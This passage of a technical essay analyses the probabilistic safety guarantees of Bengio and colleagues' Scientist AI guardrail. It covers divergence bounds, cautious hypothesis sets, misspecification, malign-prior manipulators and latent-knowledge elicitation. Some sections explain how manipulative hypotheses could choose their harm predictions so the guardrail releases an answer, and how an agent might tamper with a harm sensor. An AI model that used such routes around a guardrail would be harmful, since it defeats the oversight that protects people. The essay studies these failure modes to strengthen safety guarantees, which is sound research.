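C_bad limits the worst-case change in the share of dangerous predictors. An alternative is to limit how much training changes the whole distribution within a band, measured by the same divergence as in PAC-Bayes. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proves the inequality needed for this and uses it to show that an algorithm whose output carries little information about its training data will generalize. There, the rare event is a sample that makes a bad rule look good. The paper notes that the proof closely resembles those of PAC-Bayes bounds.

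Neither they nor Bengio and colleagues apply the inequality to dangerous predictors. The application that follows, with its numbers, is an original calculation.

Within one loss band, let r be the share of dangerous predictors before training and p the share after it. Let KL be the divergence of the trained distribution from the initial one within that band. Sorting the predictors into just two groups, dangerous and safe, throws away detail and so cannot increase the divergence. Hence

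KL ≥ p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The right-hand side contains p ln(1/r), which is large if dangerous predictors were very rare and are now common. It also contains (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − r)), which is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is never below −ln 2, the value it takes when p is one half. Therefore

KL ≥ p ln(1/r) − ln 2

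and rearranging gives

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/r)

One can cover all the bands at once by replacing r with R_shell and KL with its average over the bands where training ends up.

In the chatbot example from Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail makes 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of dangerous predictors, r, would be 10^−20000. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. For this r, ln(1/r) is about 46,052, so a 1% guarantee allows a divergence of about 460 nats.

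| Dangerous share before training | Largest C_bad for a 1% guarantee | Largest KL for a 1% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 10^4 | None is small enough |
| 10^−100 | 10^98 | About 1.6 nats |
| 10^−20000 | 10^19998 | About 460 nats |

The information version gives no useful bound when r is one in a million. Even if training changed nothing, so that KL were zero, the formula would give only p ≤ 5%, although the true share would still be one in a million. The ln 2 term causes this, and r has to be below about 10^−30 before the formula can guarantee p ≤ 1%.

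For extremely rare events the inequality is nearly exact. For example, a training process that leaves the distribution within a band unchanged in 99 runs out of 100 and lands on a dangerous predictor in the other has a divergence of about 460.5 nats, just over the limit. So nobody can improve the inequality much without knowing something about the direction in which training moves predictors. Bassily and colleagues make the same point with an event that has probability 1/n under the reference and one half in reality. Their limit approaches one half as n grows.

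Suppose the weights within a band start out with independent normal distributions, and training shifts each weight's average across runs by a tenth of its standard deviation. Each shift adds 0.005 nats, so 92,000 weights would use up the allowance of 460 nats, and large networks have billions of weights. The divergence between predictors may be much smaller than the divergence between weights, because many settings of the weights give the same answers. The change in loss from one band to another also doesn't count. Still, it would be surprising if ordinary training of a large network stayed within 460 nats.

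The calculation is pessimistic in that it counts every change training makes within a band, including changes that have nothing to do with harm. Bengio and colleagues show that the factor by which training enriches the dangerous set equals the average reweighting over the dangerous predictors alone. A training process could therefore change the distribution by millions of nats and leave the dangerous share unchanged. But to use that fact, a developer must argue about where dangerous predictors lie and what training makes more likely, which brings back the assumptions about C_bad. A limit on KL would avoid those assumptions, but probably no useful training method could meet it.

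### Doubt about the argument itself

A figure like 10^−20000 is the probability of a bad outcome if the argument for it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that readers of a risk assessment need the overall probability, which also depends on the chance that the argument is flawed. With X for the bad outcome and A now standing for "the argument is sound",

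P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the case where the report is flawed.

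Suppose the product of C_bad and R_shell is one in a million, there is a 10% chance that the assumptions behind it are false, and 5% of training runs produce a dangerous predictor if they are. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is then about 0.5%. Reducing the product to 10^−20000 would leave that figure essentially unchanged, but reducing the chance of false assumptions from 10% to 5% would halve it. A reader who doesn't know how often training produces a dangerous predictor when the assumptions are false can only say that the overall probability is at most about 10%.

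A similar case arose in particle physics, where some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, though physicists had published no such figure. It also cites the physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote in another context that a prediction of low risk means nothing if its underlying assumptions are much more uncertain. Her point seems to apply to 10^−20000 too. The number may help to explain why coordinated errors are rare, but nobody should quote it as a probability.

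Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into its theory, its model and its calculations. Calculations go wrong more often than people expect. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, and Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate. This matters little for Theorem 5.26, because its proof takes four lines and anyone can check it. The larger doubt is about the model, which assumes that dangerous predictors are rare in the bands a particular network reaches and that its training leaves them rare. The 10% figure may well be too favourable to the argument, since Bengio and colleagues have not themselves shown that R_shell is small in any specific scenario.

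Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a moderate estimate. But when an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any alternative estimate is higher, so allowing for error raises the total. Although every argument might be flawed, Ord and colleagues argue that such assurances aren't hopeless, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have an independent 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time. In the example above, the overall probability would drop from 0.5% to about 0.05%.

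Independent safety arguments are hard to get from a single theory. The arguments for a small R_shell and a small C_bad both assume that harm takes many coordinated errors, and the certificate needs both quantities to be small, so neither argument can substitute for the other. The fallback result for unlimited training assumes, as the certificate does, that the guardrail is adequate. Confining a model during training, as OpenAI does, is closer to independent, because a sandbox can hold whether or not dangerous predictors are rare.

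## Bounding the harm that an honest posterior would miss

Even a predictor that matched the honest posterior exactly could release a harmful answer, because the posterior can be wrong about the world. Suppose 100 equally plausible hypotheses remain about a new pesticide. Ninety-nine predict no harm, and the true one gives serious harm a probability of 50%. The posterior probability of harm is the average over all 100, or 0.5%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would approve the pesticide.

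*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a guardrail that estimates harm using the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible, instead of averaging across hypotheses. The paper assumes that one of the hypotheses is right, though nobody knows which, so an action is safe enough if it is safe enough under all of them. But some hypotheses are far less credible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to ignore, and the right rule depends on whether the data are independent.

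### Independent data

Suppose each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, like tosses of a coin. Suppose also that the hypotheses can be numbered in a list, no two describe the same distribution, and the true one has a prior above zero. A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 then implies that the posterior weight of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate. If a coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 60% of the time, 1,000 tosses add about 20 on average to the natural log of the odds in favor of the truth, which is equivalent to multiplying those odds by several hundred million.

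For each hypothesis, the guardrail multiplies the posterior weight by the probability of harm, and then picks the hypothesis with the largest product. Call this the cautious hypothesis. By definition,

weight(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ weight(true) × harm(true)

Once the true hypothesis has the largest weight, the cautious one can satisfy this inequality only if its probability of harm is at least as high as the true one's. So after some number of observations, the guardrail never again underestimates harm.

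The theorem doesn't give that number, and a developer cannot tell from the data whether training has reached it. Before then, the guardrail can badly underestimate harm. For example, suppose a false hypothesis has 90% of the weight and a harm estimate of 1%, while the true hypothesis has 1% of the weight and a harm estimate of 50%. Multiplying weight by harm gives 0.009 for the false hypothesis and 0.005 for the true one, so the guardrail uses the estimate of 1%.

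### Dependent data

Real data are rarely independent draws, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next and the world changes. The posterior may then never concentrate on the true hypothesis. Even so, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight, however long the data continue.

The proof follows the quantity W, which is 1 divided by the weight of the true hypothesis. Let w_j be the current weight of hypothesis j, and p_j(z) the probability it gives to the next observation being z, with a star for the true hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, after observing z,

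new W = Σ_j w_j p_j(z) / (w_* p_*(z))

To find the expected value of the new W, multiply by the true probability p_*(z) and add over all possible observations. The two factors of p_*(z) cancel:

expected new W ≤ (1/w_*) × Σ_j w_j × Σ_z p_j(z) = 1/w_*

The first step is an inequality because the average leaves out any observation that has probability 0 under the true hypothesis. The last step holds because each hypothesis's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the weights. So W never rises on average.

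Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits such a gambler's chance of winning big. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches λ times its starting value is at most 1/λ. A gambler with more than a 1 in 100 chance of turning $1 into $100 could stop at $100 and come out ahead on average, so the game would have to be in her favor. W starts at 1/prior, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δ × prior) is at most δ. Since W is the reciprocal of the posterior weight, the chance that the posterior weight ever falls to δ × prior or below is also at most δ.

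A developer can set a threshold α = δ × (prior weight of the truth), ignore every hypothesis whose posterior weight is below it, and take the highest probability of harm among the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis never falls below the threshold, so this maximum is at least the true probability of harm at every moment and in every context.

The paper's Proposition 4.5 uses a slightly larger set of hypotheses than a fixed threshold of α would give. It ranks hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, with α strictly less than δ times the prior. If α is 10% and the top two hypotheses have weights of 60% and 9.5%, the second falls below the fixed threshold, but the paper's rule keeps it because 9.5% is more than a tenth of 69.5%. The combined weight never exceeds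 1, so the paper's set contains every hypothesis above the fixed threshold, and the guarantee holds for both sets. The paper's set also has the small advantage of never being empty.

The paper uses an example with two hypotheses to show that the limit on the posterior weight can't be improved in general. The first observation is always a 1 under the false hypothesis, and is a 1 with probability δ under the true one. Under both, every later observation is a fair coin toss. If δ and the prior weight of the true hypothesis are both 1%, an initial 1 reduces that weight to about 0.01%, and later tosses don't change it.

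The cautious set also helps with a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose H means "harm occurred" under one hypothesis and "the sensor recorded harm" under another. As long as the sensor works, the two fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change. With a small enough α, both probably stay in the set, and the guardrail uses the higher of their estimates. The guardrail could therefore block an agent's first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis. A successful attempt would produce data that favor the second hypothesis.

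### The price of caution

Suppose the true hypothesis takes 20 bits to write down, so its prior weight is 2^−20, about one in a million. For a 99% guarantee, δ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.01 times that weight, or about 9.5 × 10^−9. Since the weights add to 1, roughly 10^8 hypotheses could lie above the threshold. The guardrail has to find the one that predicts the most harm, and a single hypothesis that predicts disaster is enough to block an answer.

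It is easy to construct an alarming hypothesis by adding an exception to the true one, such as "but releasing this answer causes a disaster". No data collected so far can count against the new hypothesis, because it differs from the truth only in what happens next. If the truth has nearly all the posterior weight and each extra bit halves the weight, an exception stays above the line as long as it takes 26 bits or fewer. That is about three characters of text, so perhaps few exceptions would fit. But a true account of the world would take far more than 20 bits. If it takes 1,000, the line drops to 0.01 × 2^−1000 and exceptions of up to 1,006 bits stay above it, which is enough to describe a disaster briefly for almost any answer.

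Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists overcaution among the unsolved problems. It suggests having a mentor show the agent harmless behavior, but doesn't bound how much the guardrail would overestimate harm. It also notes that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior. Developers have to guess α because nobody knows the prior weight of the truth. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − α/prior, so it is worthless if α is larger than the prior.

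The guardrail in the 2026 design averages over hypotheses and compares releasing an answer with withholding it. This may cancel many of the strange exceptions, because "withholding this answer causes a disaster" is about as short as the version about releasing it. But the average gives only a weak guarantee about the truth. It is at least the truth's weight times the truth's probability of harm, so

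true probability of harm ≤ average / weight of the truth

If all we know about that weight is that it exceeds 9.5 × 10^−9, an average of one in a billion guarantees only that the true probability is at most about 10%, and an average of one in 100 million guarantees nothing. The paper proves a slightly tighter bound, Proposition 4.3, and warns that this bound could easily exceed 1.

### An exploding slot machine

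The paper tests these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. Each arm has a random 10-bit string that the agent can see. A single hidden 10-bit string determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its string and the hidden one have a 1, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible hidden strings as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule after each pull. It favors arms with high expected rewards.

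If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Each guardrail blocks an arm when its estimate of the chance of an explosion exceeds a limit, C. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, or fewer if the guardrail blocks every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes.

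| Guardrail's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability ("cheating") | Almost no deaths for small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths for small C, frequent deaths for larger C |
| Cautious set, α near 0 | Few deaths, little reward, almost every arm blocked |
| Cautious set, α near 1 | Few arms blocked, frequent deaths |
| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as the set with low α |

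The cheating guardrail fails at C = 0.1 because small risks add up. Over 25 pulls, a 10% risk on each pull gives a 93% chance of dying. For intermediate values of α, the cautious set did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

Each hidden string has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 99% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00001, and any α above 0.001 has no guarantee. The middling values are probably well above that. In a separate test, in which the agent pulled arms at random without blocking or explosions, the guardrail overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires when α was large. This came mostly from the safer arms, and for arms with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm when α was large.

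So the experiment supports the theorem but gives little reason to prefer the cautious set in practice. The experiment is also an easy case, since a computer can check all 1,024 hypotheses exactly and the true one is always among them.

### When no hypothesis is true

That last condition is realizability. Bengio and colleagues require at least one correct causal model among the hypotheses and give every model a prior above zero. They point out that their models can be programs of any length and that programs can express every known scientific theory. This is a reasonable argument that a correct program exists, but that program would have to describe the whole world, including the computer that runs the predictor, and could be enormously long. Its prior weight, though above zero, would then be so small that the bounds for dependent data would be useless.

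If the true hypothesis is missing, more data may not help. In an example from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a coin is fair but the only two hypotheses favor heads or tails by the same amount, say 70% to 30%. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the hypothesis that favors heads has a posterior probability of 99.98%. If tails is the harmful outcome, its estimated probability is then 30% instead of 50%. The posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and in the other, forever. The cautious set wouldn't help either, because with a threshold of 0.5% it would have dropped the hypothesis that favors tails after those 100 tosses.

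More often, the posterior concentrates on the false hypothesis that fits the data best overall, but that hypothesis may predict harm poorly. Suppose each observation records a fair coin toss and whether an accident happened, and accidents happen once in 10,000 observations on average. Hypothesis A is right about the coin but puts the chance of an accident at one in a million. Hypothesis B is right about accidents but puts the chance of heads at 52%. Relative to the true probabilities, A loses an average of about 0.00036 nats of log-likelihood per observation and B loses about 0.0008, so after 100,000 observations the odds favor A by roughly 10^19 to 1. The posterior then still understates the risk a hundredfold, even though about ten accidents have happened.

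Statisticians have studied this problem in much simpler settings. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), show that Bayesian inference can go wrong even when fitting straight-line relationships, if the model's assumptions about noise are false. They fix this by raising the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, confidence after the 55 heads would be only about 70%, though it would swing wildly again over a long enough series of tosses.

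A different reply is to use hypotheses that leave some things open. A hypothesis could say that heads has a probability between 30% and 70%, rather than exactly 70%, and a cautious reasoner would plan for the worst value in that range. The truth then only has to fit one of these partial descriptions. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning on such sets of probabilities. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the idea to an agent that chooses repeatedly among options, and proves that its expected total shortfall in reward grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the results of only one recommended action and allow anything to follow from the others. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical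 RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) extends the work to reinforcement learning.

These results address realizability more directly than a larger list of programs would, but they limit only the total reward that an agent loses while it learns. Over 10,000 rounds, a square-root bound allows the agent to lose 100 rounds' worth of reward or more. An investor might accept that, but the bound offers little protection when a single loss could be a catastrophe. Bengio hopes for harm bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, but no such bound exists yet for the Scientist AI.

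Theorem 5.26 doesn't depend on any of this, because it uses the honest posterior to measure danger. If realizability fails, the theorem is still true, but the posterior's estimate of the danger may be badly wrong.

### Hypotheses that contain manipulators

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, may be "malign". This prior favors simple hypotheses. It covers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar prior, a broad one over causal models that favors short descriptions.

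*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) develops Christiano's argument. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that reasoners elsewhere rely on the universal prior, and make their universe output accurate predictions of what those reasoners observe. Their program would then fit the data as well as the truth does, until they found a prediction worth falsifying. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example in which people ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, then act on the prediction.

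The manipulators' program might even be shorter than the true one. The true program has to specify a universe and where in it the reasoner's data come from, while the manipulators can single out places where important decisions happen. If their program were 10 bits shorter, it would have 1,024 times the weight of the true program, and that ratio would not change as long as both predicted equally well.

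Not everyone accepts this. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth describes his earlier view that the universal prior is simply correct reasoning, so if it gives serious weight to being inside a simulation, we should too, and nobody is attacking anything. He has since partly changed his mind. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the manipulators could understand the reasoner well enough to control it while using less computation than the reasoner needs. One reply to that post is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency.

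A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that a reasoner with limited computing time can make only a limited number of mistakes. Its total loss is at most about 1,000 bits more than that of any efficient predictor 1,000 bits long. But giving a probability of one in a million to a disaster that then happens adds only about 20 bits of loss, so the limit allows about 50 disasters. The limit also holds only if the reasoner learns from each mistake. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset, so a manipulative hypothesis would lose weight during deployment only if the context for later questions included the earlier failures.

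Bengio and colleagues respond to this worry in Appendix C.3 by arguing that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one, because conditioning on data gives it no goal for its own answers. If a malicious explanation came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. They also argue that such a posterior would assign a higher probability to harm, because the malicious agent would be predicted to cause it, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. If a malicious process were instead hidden in the network's weights, it would make the predictor depart from the posterior, and the arguments about rare dangerous predictors would apply.

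The point about caution holds for an attacker who doesn't control what a hypothesis predicts. For example, if the data suggest that a hacker has broken into a power station, an honest posterior should assign a higher probability to harm. But Christiano's manipulators choose what their hypothesis predicts, so they can make it predict no harm.

The guardrail uses log-odds, which gives some protection against this. Suppose the manipulators' hypothesis has 1,024 times the weight of the truth and puts the risk of disaster at one in a million whether or not the system releases an answer. Under the true hypothesis, releasing it raises the risk from one in a million to 50%. The weighted average then rises from one in a million to about 490 in a million, an increase of 6.2 in log-odds. Because the background risk is so low, even a tiny weight on the truth is enough to make the guardrail withhold the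 answer.

However, the manipulators could predict a 50% risk whether or not the system answers. The average would then rise by only 0.002 in log-odds, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would release the answer. A limit of 0.00023 would block it, but not if the manipulators' program were 14 bits shorter than the true one instead of 10. Designers might notice, though, that the predictor expects a 50% chance of disaster even from a system that never answers anything.

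Asking for explanations seems more promising. If the posterior gave nearly all its probability to manipulators having produced the data, asking an accurate predictor would reveal this, provided that ordinary language could express the idea. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare doesn't help, because a manipulative hypothesis inside the posterior is part of the training target. A predictor that copied the posterior perfectly would have zero loss and count as safe. Nobody knows whether any manipulative hypothesis is a short enough program to matter, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is.

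### Guardrail adequacy and the limit result

Write a_H(Q) for the actual rise that decides whether a predictor Q counts as dangerous. Guardrail adequacy is then the assumption that

a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe

Even when the guardrail runs on the posterior itself, its rule doesn't ensure adequacy, because small increases in the probability of harm from many answers can combine. Bengio and colleagues say that designers have to check or assume adequacy for each harmful event and each kind of deployment. Nobody can compute the posterior, so designers have to argue for adequacy from the value of α, the number of answers and how the effects combine.

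Adequacy limits only the risk calculated under the posterior. The inequality for averages gives a rough idea of the true risk, though this calculation appears in neither paper. Suppose the deployment stays within its budget, so the total risk under the posterior is at most one in 100,000. If the true hypothesis has a tenth of the posterior weight, the true risk is at most one in 10,000. If it has a thousandth, the true risk could be as high as one in 100. If it has only the minimum weight that Ville's inequality guarantees in the 20-bit example, the inequality for averages doesn't limit the true risk.

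The fallback result for long training, in Appendix A of the 2026 paper, combines adequacy with accuracy, the assumption that the predictor Q_t approaches P_n. The guardrail's decisions should then approach those of a guardrail that runs on the posterior, which gives

a_H(Q_t) → a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe

The result doesn't require realizability, because the predictor is both trained to match the posterior and evaluated against it. For the same reason, if the posterior were manipulated, longer training would only bring the predictor closer to it.

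The result gives no convergence rate and does not cover how closely a real predictor matches the posterior. A developer relying on this result alone could not tell when the system had been trained long enough to deploy.

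## Checking what the training data and questions must supply

Theorem 5.26 measures danger by the honest posterior, so it holds even if the training data don't reveal a hazard. Bengio and colleagues therefore add requirements on what the dataset contains and which questions are used in training. Most of these requirements support their claim that the predictor is accurate, and the fallback result for long training depends on that claim.

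### What the records have to reveal

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. As the dataset grows, its mutual information with the true workings of the world has to approach the most that observation could ever supply:

I(D_n; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞

Here D_n is the first n records, W is the causal model, and O is everything observable, including whatever follows from observations by deduction.

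The well records from the earlier example fall short of this. They leave one bit of uncertainty between "shallow wells are toxic" and "wells near farms are toxic", and a million more records of shallow wells near farms and deep wells far from them would not reduce it. Testing one shallow well far from any farm with a kit that is right 80% of the time would reduce it by about 0.28 bits.

This requirement is weaker than it looks. It describes a limit, so no finite dataset can satisfy or violate it. O also covers only what the data-collection process has some chance of recording. If nobody would ever drill a shallow well far from a farm, the requirement can hold while the question remains unanswered. The same is probably true of many catastrophic harms, because nobody will run the experiment that would show how they happen.

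True records can also mislead if someone chooses which ones to include. Suppose a firm runs 50 field trials of a pesticide, 10 of which find harm, and publishes only the other 40. A reasoner who started out considering every rate of harm equally likely, and who treats the published trials as a random sample, would estimate the rate at 1 in 42, or 2.4%, although 20% of the trials found harm.

The posterior in this design can do better, because it also models how records get selected. Suppose the prior gives a 10% probability that the firm publishes only clean trials. Forty clean records are certain under that hypothesis but have a probability of only 1 in 41 under honest publication, so the probability of selective publication rises to 82%. A selective firm's records carry no information about the rate of harm, so the overall estimate of that rate rises to about 41%, which errs on the side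 of caution.

That protection works only if the prior gives enough weight to the right kind of selection. Bengio and colleagues exclude data chosen to steer what happens after deployment, as well as a prior engineered for that purpose. They think such selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident. This seems right for deliberate steering, but data can also be skewed without anyone intending it. Journals prefer striking results, for example, and companies keep accident reports private.

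Past data also help with future questions only if the world keeps working the same way. The paper requires that every future variable have a past one with the identical mechanism, meaning the same function from causes to effect. Bengio and colleagues defend this strict assumption by pointing out that the laws of physics don't change. If a future variable had no such match, past data would do little to constrain the forecast, and the estimate would come mostly from the prior.

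Even when the rule holds, past data may show how a mechanism behaves in only some of the conditions it governs. Suppose some patients have taken drug A and others drug B, none has taken both, and none came to harm. These records are consistent with both drugs being harmless, but also with the combination being deadly. A patient who takes both is subject to the same mechanism as the earlier patients, but the records don't show whether that mechanism makes the combination deadly. The data may leave a similar gap for a widely used predictor, since few earlier forecasters have answered so many people at once.

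### Marking records as facts or claims

Bayes' rule treats whatever is in the dataset as certain. If the dataset records a regulator's statement that a pesticide is harmless as a claim, it is certain only that the regulator said so. Suppose the pesticide is initially as likely to be harmful as harmless, and the regulator is ten times as likely to call it harmless if it is harmless as if it is harmful. The claim then raises the probability that it is harmless to 91%. Five independent trials, each with a result four times as likely if the pesticide is harmful, would lower this to about 1%. But if the processing step had marked the statement as a fact, the probability would be 100%, and no number of trials could lower it.

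This is why the predictor may learn only from marked records, with "claim" as the default. Deciding which records to mark as facts still takes judgement. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact, although it is not a single measurement, a program's output or a theorem, and they let designers treat some scientific statements as facts. They expect rare errors and recommend quality checks, with more abstention where safety is critical. But if the processing step wrongly marked even one record in a million as a fact, a dataset of ten billion records would lead the posterior to assign probability 1 to 10,000 unverified statements.

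Existing language models make the kind of mistake that the marks are meant to prevent. If a user says she believes a well is clean and then asks whether she believes it, the correct answer is yes, even if the well is toxic. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark with 13 tasks of this sort, each using both true and false statements. Models often fail to acknowledge a user's belief when it is false, according to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). This later paper varies the test with 18 verbs and with instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking, and it reports that the wording matters. A uniform mark on every record should help, because the distinction would no longer depend on a verb.

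Some evidence suggests that networks can learn what such marks mean. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on text with random tags that indicated whether the text was useful. In later training, the models made more use of new text tagged as useful. This is encouraging, but training a network from scratch on marked data is a much larger step. Bengio and colleagues leave validating their marking scheme to future work. In the meantime, they suggest a less expensive experiment in which an existing language model is fine-tuned on marked data with the new objective to see whether its safety and reasoning improve.

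The scheme has the most difficulty with topics that have almost no facts to mark. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for most topics people care about, such as what humans want, psychology or history, there are usually only claims, which often contradict each other. On these topics, the network would have to rely almost entirely on statements whose truth nobody has recorded to learn what a factual question means.

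### What a factual question means

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models communication as a speaker who turns a meaning into words, given some context, and a listener who tries to recover the meaning. A text dataset contains the words and perhaps some of the context, but not the meanings. So even a network that always distinguishes "the well is toxic" from "someone said the well is toxic" may attach the wrong meaning to the first sentence.

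Suppose a sensor in the well turns red when the water is toxic, and someone has taped over it. A network that predicts the village's records well might represent the tape internally, because the tape explains why people fall ill while the sensor stays green. When a user asks whether the water is toxic, the network could have learned to give either its own best estimate or what an inspector would conclude from the sensor. These answers agree whenever the inspector is right, so checking answers only in those cases during training cannot show which one the network learned to give.

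This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in a 2021 report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Even answers that look honest may not reflect what the model has computed internally.

Bengio and colleagues rely partly on the breadth of the data. The same words, "the well is toxic", have to help explain test results, illnesses, newspaper reports and translations of those reports. A reading that differs from the ordinary one should explain these less well, and it takes extra bits to describe. Suppose the data include ten wells that inspectors passed but whose users later fell ill, and each case is four times as likely under the ordinary reading as under the inspector reading. Together, the ten cases favor the ordinary reading by 4^10, or about a million to one. But if nobody discovered a taped sensor or connected an illness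 to one, the data would include no such cases and both readings would fit equally well.

Their other safeguard makes the predictor reason through the companion component's intermediate statements. For a report that the well is clean, these must include "the well is clean" and may include "the sensor is covered". Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance that the sensor is covered, with a 40% chance of toxic water if it is and a 5% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of toxic water is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 37%. To answer 5% instead, the predictor would have to change at least one of these numbers, and any mismatch with its other estimates about sensors and illness would raise the loss.

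This makes a false reassurance harder to produce and easier to audit. However, the design lets the network answer directly, without intermediate statements, and a guardrail that used direct answers would lose this protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could encode knowledge that no statement expresses, so they call their solution partial. They argue that the safety bound doesn't need a complete solution, because hidden knowledge matters for safety only if it leads to a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, and they expect predictors with such patterns to be rare.

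An experiment listed on LawZero's research page shows that models can report some of their internal states. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by masking part of the activity or adding noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. However, the experimenters knew the right answer and could check the model's response against it, and eliciting latent knowledge is hardest when nobody can do that.

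Developers can test for some wrong readings by asking the same thing in several ways. Bengio and colleagues propose paraphrases, translations, contradictions and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. These tests would detect a network whose reading changes with the wording. The inspector reading would probably pass the paraphrase and translation tests, because rewording or translating a question doesn't change what the inspector concluded. To detect it, developers need cases where they know the inspector was wrong.

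The earlier example of a vaguely worded harm showed that the guardrail also needs the predictor to consider every plausible reading. Bengio and colleagues call this semantic coverage and assume that enough data and computing power will produce it. They restrict their accuracy claim to statements with a definite truth value and say that the system is not guaranteed to find moral truths. Designers are therefore safer wording the harmful event, H, in terms like "fewer than ten people lose their homes", which has a definite truth value, than in terms like "nobody's treatment is unfair", which may not.

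### How much training weight harm questions get

A predictor can learn the right meaning of a question and still answer it badly if the question rarely appears in training. Bengio and colleagues require the total loss to be a weighted average over questions, with at least a share τ_s of the weight on questions about H. These must include every question whose released answer could change the probability of H. They do not specify how large τ_s should be.

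If no question can have a negative loss, the average loss on any family of questions is at most the total loss divided by the family's share of the weight. For example, if the total loss is 0.0001, the family's average loss is at most 0.0001 divided by that share.

| Questions | Share of training weight | Highest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.0001 |
| All harm questions | 1% | 0.01 |
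| One ten-thousandth of the harm questions, by weight | 0.0001% | 100 |

If the loss is the squared difference between two probabilities, it can never exceed 1, so a limit of 100 would allow the predictor to be completely wrong about every question in that small family. If developers spread the weight on harm evenly over 10,000 kinds of hazard, each kind is such a family. Raising the share for harm questions from 1% to 10% would lower the limit for each hazard only from 100 to 10, which is still above the maximum loss.

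Small probabilities cause a further problem, even with perfect coverage. Suppose the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the honest answer from the predictor's answer, and the predictor estimates a risk of 1 in 100,000 as 1 in a million. The loss on that question is only 0.000014 nats. Making this mistake on every harm question would add 0.00000014 to the total loss, about 1/700 of the 0.0001 in the example. Yet the predictor would understate every risk by 2.3 in log-odds, as much as the whole deployment budget in the earlier example with A_safe.

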